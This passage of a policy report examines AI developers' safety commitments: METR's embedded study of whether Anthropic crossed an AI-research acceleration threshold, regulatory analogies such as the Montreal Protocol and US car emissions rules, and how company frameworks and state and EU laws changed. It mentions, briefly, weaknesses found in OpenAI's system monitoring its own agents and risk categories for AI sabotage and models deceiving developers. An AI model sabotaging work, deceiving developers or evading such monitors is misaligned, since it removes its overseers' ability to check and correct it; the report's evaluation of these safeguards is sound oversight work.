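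They wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the main estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. A company that could choose its own method might therefore get a result on either side of the threshold without inventing any data.

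The policy requires the doubling to be due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and METR couldn't publish some of the evidence behind its guess.

Measuring staff productivity instead would have produced a very different result. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks this is consistent with overall progress doubling.

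Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and researchers have to do 4 to 9 times as much work (2² to 3²). Because they also use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times.

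These figures are rough, but they show how much the definition of the threshold matters. If the threshold had been a doubling of staff productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it well before November. Its policy explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of doubling.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic next discussed the threshold in documents for its share offering. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had already failed to notice one in time and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

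In the version of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic relied partly on forecasts for future models, which makes sense for a safety warning because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, a company has already built the models that produced the result. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts among the evidence it couldn't describe. The filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic had in mind or give the increase in the pace of progress it expected.

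Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay in training the next model. Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them later.

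The pause doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier. A short pause whose timing and length the company chooses is much easier to accept than the halt Karnofsky feared, which could have lasted years.

### Why the declaration came in November

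Anthropic declared the threshold met nine months after removing the rule that would have made such a declaration so burdensome. We would expect this timing if the old rule had distorted its judgment, but its models had also become much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An honest company could therefore have judged that the threshold was not met in February but was met by November.

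Outside evaluators had also seen the private evidence. METR's staff had been inside Anthropic for almost three months, and Anthropic made its declaration five days after METR published. If Anthropic had denied being near the threshold, these evaluators could have contradicted it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so METR is unlikely to have simply found what it expected.

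The share offering also changed the incentives. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration document, so denying a crossing could have become more expensive than admitting it. The company may even have wanted to admit a crossing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan, and investors who believed in that plan might welcome news that AI had already doubled the rate of progress.

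Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to write honest Risk Reports once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a halt. There is some support for this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of the reports at first, wrote that the August report revealed alarming information the company didn't have to disclose. But the August report's public description of the acceleration was less open than the private one.

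The record is therefore consistent with the distortion claim but gives it little support, because the models, the evaluators and the company's legal position all changed within a few months. Anthropic could make the claim easier to test in future by publishing, in every Risk Report, its estimated probability that each threshold has been crossed. Readers could then see whether the company demands more certainty before declaring a threshold crossed when the consequences would be burdensome.

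### Embedded evaluators

Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the halt so that Anthropic could judge its models more honestly. The Gujarat trial suggests keeping the penalty and giving the judgement to someone the penalty wouldn't affect. In the earlier example, an evaluator who loses nothing from a halt has no reason to wait for 80 per cent certainty.

Embedded evaluators are a partial step in that direction. Anthropic compared the six METR staff it admitted in October to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers. METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met a threshold and how to respond.

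METR's position has improved quickly. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR wasn't trying to check whether the model had crossed any particular threshold. By the November study, METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic no longer had the veto it had held over METR's October review, though it could still remove non-public information.

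| | New system in Gujarat | METR's November study of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the evaluator** | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| **Who paid** | A central fund | Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models |
| **Who repeated the measurements** | A second team of engineers | No independent team with the same access |
| **Who controlled the evidence** | The evaluators reported to the regulator | Anthropic could redact what METR published |
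| **What a crossing could lead to** | Legal penalties | More outside review, but no required halt |

Anthropic said the evidence it redacted from METR's study could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if the purpose is to slow the race. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without publishing the redacted evidence.

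METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. An evaluator with a legal right to the data could have insisted on finishing it.

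OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement with more evaluators. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four evaluators could make it harder for the company to rely on a single friendly one, provided at least two of them examine the same question.

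Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had inside access to OpenAI for three weeks and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. Whoever judges whether a threshold has been crossed also needs the authority to check such fixes.

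No frontier developer yet has a mandatory halt that an outside evaluator can trigger. Amodei's proposed legislation would come closer. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the law would block any that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Companies would still have a reason to hide that a model had crossed a threshold, so the testers would need secure funding, a right to see the data and a way to check one another's results.

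## How standards tighten or stall in other industries

Governments that can't agree on a strict rule often settle for a weak one and plan to tighten it later. The US federal minimum wage shows how that plan can fail. The wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009. Sixteen years later Congress had not raised it again, and by then inflation had cut its buying power by about a third. The law has no schedule for increases and no link to prices, so Congress has to pass a new law for every increase.

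Other governments have set a standard far above current practice and expected companies to catch up. Both approaches have sometimes worked and sometimes stalled.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty was fairly modest. According to the EPA's summary, *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, developed countries had to cut their consumption to half its 1986 level by 1998. Governments then tightened the treaty twice in five years.

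| Meeting | Cut in CFCs required of developed countries |
|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | 50 per cent by 1998 |
| **London, 1990** | 100 per cent by 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | 75 per cent by 1994 and 100 per cent by 1996 |

The Copenhagen meeting also set deadlines for other chemicals, including an end to halons by 1994, as BuildingGreen's *Faster CFC Phase-out* reported. The EPA now expects the ozone layer to heal fully by around the middle of this century.

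The treaty made its limits fairly easy to tighten. Governments had to review them against the latest science at least every four years, starting in 1990. A large enough majority could speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covered, and the new schedule bound every member, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical took longer, because each country had to ratify the change. The UN Environment Programme lists the faster schedules agreed in London as taking effect in 1991 and the addition of new chemicals in 1992.

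The cost of complying also fell. Once chemical companies knew that half their market would disappear, they had a strong reason to develop substitutes. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The treaty was only part of the reason, since scientists were also finding that the ozone layer was in worse condition than governments had thought in 1987.

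Countries that stayed out faced pressure too, because members restricted trade in CFCs with them. An encyclopedia entry, *Montreal Protocol*, notes that these restrictions stopped companies from escaping the limits by moving factories to a non-member country and exporting back to members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund.

A treaty's trade restrictions become more effective as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out but loses 0.5 in trade for every country that has joined. It still comes out ahead if four have joined, since it loses only 2, but if eight have joined it loses 4 and would do better to join. Once membership passes six, every country still outside has a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified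 it.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme builds tightening into its rules. Since 1999 it has set energy efficiency standards for products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials find the most efficient model on sale, consider how much the technology is likely to improve, and set a standard based on both. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet it, and officials can then review the market and set a higher one.

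Suppose the best refrigerator on the market uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year, and officials make that the standard. Each manufacturer has to meet it on average across all the refrigerators it sells, so a company complies if it sells equal numbers of a model that uses 280 kilowatt-hours and one that uses 320. The 280 model may then become the basis of the next standard. If a company falls short, the government can publish its name, order it to improve and eventually fine it.

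The Japanese government reported that refrigerators became 55 per cent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30 per cent or so it had expected. Air conditioners improved by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2004, close to the expected 66. The programme had no comparison group, and the refrigerator standard may not have been very demanding, since manufacturers beat it by so much. Still, no one could credibly call the standard impossible to meet, because a product already on sale came close to it.

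This also limits how fast the programme can tighten standards, since officials can't demand much that nobody has built. A manufacturer may even hesitate to sell an excellent model if its others are poor, because that model could raise the standard they have to meet. A company whose whole range is good has the opposite incentive, since a higher standard costs its competitors more. Officials can also leave unusual products out of the comparison, as they did with hybrid cars when they set fuel standards for 2015.

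An AI regulator could use the same method by letting developers choose their own defences against jailbreaks, then requiring every developer to match the best one within two years. The regulator would need a way to learn about the best defence, because a developer might hide it to avoid raising the standard for its other products.

### American car standards

California had tried something similar to Top Runner in the early 1960s. It required pollution controls on cars only after several developers had shown that they had working devices at a reasonable price. Carmakers had little reason to hurry, because they could delay the rule by not developing the devices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of conspiring to do this.

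Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required emissions cuts that no carmaker yet knew how to achieve. According to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), cars sold in the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 cars. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The penalty was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

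The Act also let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. The carmakers had to show, among other things, that they had tried in good faith. The agency struggled to judge their claims, partly because the settlement of the 1969 case had banned carmakers from sharing research on pollution controls, which left everyone short of information.

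In 1972 the EPA refused to suspend the 1975 emissions limits for cars, but a court told it to reconsider, and it granted a suspension in April 1973. By then Honda had built a small car that met the limits. American companies doubted that Honda's engine would work in their much larger cars.

The agency set interim limits for the suspension period that were weaker than the original ones but still demanding, so carmakers could not return to their old standards.

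| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Interim limit for 1975 | Model year in which the original limit first applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrocarbons** | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| **Carbon monoxide** | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| **Nitrogen oxides** | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Even the interim limits meant cutting hydrocarbons by about 63 per cent and carbon monoxide by about 56 per cent from 1970 levels. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. After further delays, Congress postponed the standards again in 1977 and weakened the one for nitrogen oxides. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* lists missed standards, postponed deadlines and court disputes among the problems with the 1970 law.

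Carmakers did not meet the law's original limits for years, but the law got converters into cars much sooner than California's old approach probably would have, and the original limits eventually became normal. The interim limits were essential to this because each delay still left carmakers with a difficult standard to meet. The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy had no comparable fallback standard.

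The $10,000 penalty may have been too large to be believable, because the government was never likely to shut down one of the country's biggest industries. If a converter costs $200, a $10,000 fine with a 1 per cent chance of enforcement (an expected penalty of $100) deters less than a $500 fine with an 80 per cent chance ($400).

### The Paris Agreement

Members of the 2015 Paris Agreement share the demanding goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Their binding duties are mostly procedural. Each country has to submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it decides how much to promise and faces no penalty for missing its target. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last, although nobody can reject one that doesn't.

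Many countries were late even in submitting their climate pledges for 2035. The pledges were due in February 2025, but only 60 members had submitted theirs by the end of September, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). By October 2026 about two thirds of all countries had done so, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

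The pledges were also far too small. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035 if every country kept its promise. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after the smallest overshoot that UNEP still considers possible, would require a cut of 45 per cent, about three to four times as much.

UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries fulfil their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP had estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if pledges were fulfilled, but warned that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 would add about 0.1°C. The independent Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) similarly found that climate action had essentially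 stalled for five years and that the 2035 pledges had not meaningfully improved the outlook.

Whether a country meets its own pledge is a poor guide to its effort. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends. Most of the pledges in the 33/50 Program were similarly weak.

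The agreement may still have helped. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8 per cent a year after that. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Cheaper solar and wind power explains part of the slowdown too, and many governments were subsidising both before 2015.

The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol addressed very different problems, so the contrast between them doesn't show that binding limits would have worked for the climate. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could switch to substitutes, whereas almost every industry depends on fossil fuels. If the Paris Agreement had set a binding emissions limit for each country, with penalties for exceeding it, many countries might have refused to join.

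### Ranking companies before setting a minimum

*Ratcheting Labor Standards* (Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung, 2000) proposed that public comparison could replace a fixed rule for factories that supply international brands. Companies would report their wages, hours and working conditions to certified monitors. The monitors would check the reports, rank companies by current conditions and rate of improvement, and publish the rankings and their methods. Consumers, campaigners and governments could then put pressure on the worst performers.

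The best conditions that companies had achieved would become the standard for similar companies, and that standard would rise as the leaders improved. Practices would become minimum requirements for everyone only once they were common enough.

Sabel and colleagues thought a ranking could handle differences between factories better than a uniform rule. In their example, a modern plant of 5,000 workers and a village workshop of a dozen can't reasonably meet the same requirements, but a ranking would compare each with others of its kind. They also argued that the standards would be hard to reject as "the dreams of idealists", because competitors would already be meeting them.

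Critics answered that the scheme neglected workers' basic rights. Levinson, in *Wishful Thinking*, argued that companies lose a lot of business if the public thinks they run sweatshops but can't charge much more for clothes made in good conditions, so they will pay for certificates and monitors but won't let workers organise. Levinson noted that 34 of the 61 factories certified under one labour code were in China, where workers who tried to use the code's right to organise could be jailed. Levinson also expected companies to choose friendly monitors and disclose little unless a law forced them to. The false readings by Gujarat's pollution auditors support the worry about monitors.

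The law professor Ian Ayres worried instead that if the standard kept rising, a company could never do enough to be safe from criticism and might stop cooperating. In *Monetize Labor Practices*, he suggested publishing one number that consumers could understand, the average hourly labour cost of making a product.

*Fung, O'Rourke, and Sabel Reply* aims to help deliver the rights that existing codes promise, not to replace them. It argues that a short list of universal rights has its own weaknesses. Governments would agree only on uncontroversial rights, which might exclude a living wage, and offenders could evade the ones that made the list. For example, a dictator could stop killing union leaders but force workers into official unions run by a relative.

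Their reply is convincing for conditions that vary by degree, such as pay and ventilation. It is much weaker for forced labour, because a factory shouldn't be able to offset forced labour with better ventilation. A ranking also helps workers in the lowest-ranked factory only if somebody acts on it. The Future of Life Institute's ranking of AI developers has the same limitation, since it gives a failing company bad publicity but no new obligation.

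### How a minimum becomes a ceiling

A minimum can also prevent stricter rules if it is a maximum too. When US federal law sets only a floor, states can have stricter rules but not weaker ones. When it also sets a ceiling, they can have neither. Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that floors and ceilings have fundamentally different effects on institutions. A floor reflects a desire to minimise risk, while a ceiling reflects a fear of excessive regulation.

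If a federal standard turns out to be too weak, a floor lets any state adopt a stricter rule, and other states can see how well it works. Under a ceiling, everyone has to wait for the federal government to act, and an industry that wants to keep the weak standard only has to block change at the federal level. About 30 states now have a minimum wage above the federal $7.25, which they could not have if that figure were a ceiling.

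Federal ceilings, which stop states from setting stricter rules, have been far less common than floors, according to Buzbee (2009). The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* explains that most environmental laws set floors, which let California and Connecticut adopt stricter air quality standards. Companies often prefer a ceiling because it lets them follow one rule everywhere. Amodei has asked for a floor, although other AI companies may not want one.

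A minimum can become a ceiling even if the law allows more. A certificate that only records a pass looks the same whether a company barely passed or did far better, so the company gets little credit for further work. This may help explain why certification added so little to Responsible Care. Fung and colleagues report that the economist Guy Standing similarly feared that the International Labour Organization's short list of core labour standards would become a ceiling on workers' rights.

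### The California effect

Strict rules in one place can also raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California required new cars to have exhaust controls from the 1966 model year, and the federal government did the same for 1968 models. Congress let California keep setting stricter standards, and from 1977 it let other states copy them.

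The effect depends on a large market. Carmakers would have lost too many sales by leaving California, so they had to develop cleaner cars. Selling those cars elsewhere then cost them less than it cost competitors that hadn't developed any. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in the United States, and they supported strict European standards in the 1980s. French and Italian companies, which sold more small cars at home, resisted those standards.

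California's power also depends on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of the state's approvals, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

Strict rules spread most easily when they apply to the product. California can inspect a car wherever the company built it, but it can't easily control pollution from a factory in another country. An AI regulator could similarly test a model's defences against jailbreaks before allowing it on the market. Protecting model weights and monitoring how a company uses its models internally are more like running a factory, so a regulator would need access to the company itself. A company could also comply in one market and do less elsewhere, because software is easier than a car to adapt for each country.

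### What AI safety lacks

The three standards that rose have several features in common, and the Paris Agreement has some of them too.

| | Montreal Protocol | Top Runner | US car standards | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular review** | At least every four years | After each target year | No fixed schedule, but repeated hearings | Every five years |
| **Cheaper ways to comply** | Substitutes for CFCs | More efficient designs | Catalytic converters | Solar and wind power |
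| **Pressure through trade** | Restrictions on non-members | Applies to imports | Applies to imports | None |
| **Measurable quantity** | Tonnes of CFCs | Energy use | Grams per mile | Tonnes of greenhouse gases |
| **Somebody can impose a higher standard** | A majority of members | The government | Congress and the EPA | Nobody |

The Paris Agreement has regular reviews, cheaper technology and a measurable quantity, but it lacks trade pressure and anyone with the power to impose a higher standard. Four cases can't prove that these two missing features made the difference, particularly when the climate problem is much harder. They suggest that regular reviews aren't enough if every participant can ignore the result.

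AI developers have begun to publish regular reports, but no outside body can use them to raise a common minimum standard. A large market could put trade pressure on developers, because they want to sell their models worldwide.

The lack of a good measure is harder to fix. Two laboratories can measure a car's exhaust and get nearly the same answer, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell on either side of the threshold, depending on the method. There is no agreed unit for how safe a model is, so a regulator would struggle to require 10 per cent more safety each year.

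A mandatory wait before a new model helps to build the next one is easy to measure in days. But while catalytic converters became cheaper with practice, waiting doesn't become less of a burden, and the burden is greater when a company's competitors are close behind. A government that began with a 14-day wait might therefore find it difficult to extend it to 60 days.

Some safeguards can be counted and are likely to get cheaper. A regulator could require a developer to run its classifiers on 99 per cent of conversations, apart from approved exemptions, and raise the figure each year. That rule could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors' chats within weeks. The regulator would also have to test whether the classifiers catch dangerous requests, or developers could meet the rule with cheap classifiers that block almost nothing.

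## How AI safety commitments have tightened and loosened

Since 2023, AI companies have promised to publish more about the risks of their models, and several governments have turned those promises into law. Over the same period, the companies have weakened their promises to stop work on a model they can't make safe. Both trends are fairly easy to trace because companies publish each new version of their policies, often with a list of changes.

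### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2024

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause developing more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't comply with its safety procedures for them. It expected the requirements for the third safety level to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government proposals, described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

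Given this wording, many readers understandably thought Anthropic had bound itself. The first version had a narrow exception. GovAI notes that Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The escape clause in the second version, from October 2024, was broader and could apply to any competitor with dangerous models and weaker safeguards.

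The second version also made testing less rigid. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The first version had called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning before a six-fold increase in scale could take a model past a threshold. Anthropic dropped the six-fold figure because it couldn't predict such a margin confidently with its methods.

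In return, staff had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of only running a fixed list of tests. This standard is stricter if the people judging the case are strict, but a fixed list is easier for outsiders to check.

### The changes before Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections. In the two months before the release, it had changed two promises that applied to such models.

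In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for the fourth level before it trained any model that needed the third, so that it would always know which warning signs to look for next. It dropped that promise in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that the company had not published the tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy described the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but the original promise had also covered the tests for detecting them.

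The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic had recorded the decision in the list of changes at the end of its policy, but the summary on its website mentioned only a new promise to review all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic made the other change on 14 May, eight days before the release. Its third-level security standard, which is meant to protect against insiders stealing model weights, had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The standard still covered employees without access to the systems that process the weights, who are easier to stop.

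Anthropic called this revision minor and gave a reasonable argument for it. The third level was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with biological weapons, and they are more likely to get it through a jailbreak than from stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. But Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, and some critics suspected that it had been unable to. Outsiders couldn't check, and Karnofsky's account of staff disagreeing about what the standard covered fits either explanation.

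Anthropic made the third level somewhat less strict, then applied it to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution before it had established that the model needed it.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the wording that had implied a pause and moved the company's most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept its existing protections. In 2023 Anthropic had rejected other companies' risks as an excuse. It now argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind its competitors.

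The rewrite also removed a lower threshold that had become difficult to apply. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish and its assessments more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy left only the much higher threshold of doubling the rate of AI progress.

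This looks convenient, but Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of such models without waiting to find that they had crossed the threshold, and it published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Losing the requirement has not yet left the public with less information.

GovAI also found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, without explaining why. GovAI guessed that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to be catastrophic. Anthropic had been assessing cyberattacks but had never made them a formal category in the policy.

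Anthropic added the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and a new category for sabotage by AI systems. It has revised the policy four more times since.

| Version | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| **2.0, October 2024** | New threshold for AI research; a positive case that models are far from thresholds | Longer gap between tests; wider escape clause |
| **2.1, March 2025** | New threshold for helping states to build weapons | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
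| **2.2, May 2025** | Nothing | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| **3.0, February 2026** | Risk Reports, Roadmap and sabotage category | No implied pause; demanding safeguards become recommendations |
| **3.1, April 2026** | Clearer threshold for AI research | Nothing significant |
| **3.2, April 2026** | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
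| **3.3, May 2026** | Threshold for new weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far beyond it | The model must be able to replace scarce experts, not just help a team significantly |
| **3.4, July 2026** | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Fewer staff are guaranteed the full Risk Report |

Almost every version of Anthropic's commitments made something stricter, but most of the stricter rules concern what the company measures, reports or lets others review. The loosened rules include the promises that would have been hardest to keep, so a simple count of changes would make the improvement look steadier than it was.

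In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified how the research threshold applies when AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI tools keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic decided that this doesn't count because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also lets AI take over more of the research before any extra outside review becomes mandatory.

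### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. The framework sorted risks into four levels. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. The second version, published in April 2025, reduced the four levels to the current two. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and began tracking AI's ability to improve itself. It still committed to halting development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

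The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and a way to deal with models that might deceive their developers, and that September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally. But the February version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did something similar. Anthropic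 took much the same approach a year later.

| Framework | What competitors have to do before the company can do less | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2023** | Threaten an imminent global catastrophe | AI must be useful in preventing it |
| **Anthropic, 2024** | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Fail to adopt similar measures | None specified |
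| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Nothing, since Anthropic starts with the lower level of protection | Do more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest of the recent ones to invoke honestly, because another company must already have released a dangerous system, not just be close to building one. OpenAI must also make a public announcement, which would warn regulators that standards were weakening. The clause still depends on trusting OpenAI, because the company itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

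OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their commitments depend on what competitors did about a year before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026. GovAI worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's change, but the timing suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had some influence on Anthropic, or that all three were responding to the same competition.

### From voluntary practice to law

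California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

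The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately against theft. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Voluntary practice | Where it has become a duty | What the company still decides |
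|---|---|---|
| **Publishing a safety framework** | California, New York and Illinois | How demanding the framework is |
| **Reporting incidents** | California, New York and the EU, among others | Little, apart from borderline cases |
| **Reporting on internal models** | California, to a state agency; the EU's code, to the European Commission | How to assess the risk |
| **Independent checks** | Illinois from 2028; the EU's code in many cases | Which auditor or evaluator to hire |
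| **Protecting model weights** | The EU; California requires a description of the protection | In California, how strong the protection is |
| **Stopping when the risk is too high** | The EU's code | What level of risk is too high |

The American laws mostly made publishing and reporting mandatory. None of the three sets a fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

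The EU's code comes closest to setting a level of safety. It lists specific protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, and requires companies to guard against insiders as well as outside attackers. Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable. Anthropic has therefore kept a version of its old promise in Europe, despite removing it from the RSP. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

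Anthropic's Risk Reports also add less than they appear to, because of the new laws. GovAI points out that SB 53 and the EU's code already require companies to give governments broadly the same information. Anthropic goes further mainly by publishing it.

### Whether the law rewards weaker promises

A law that makes a company follow its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to protect its weights against an intelligence service and another promises only to encrypt them. If both encrypt their weights and do nothing else, only the more ambitious developer has broken the law.

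The fine is too small for this to matter much by itself. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. Lawsuits, bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably worry companies more than California's fine.

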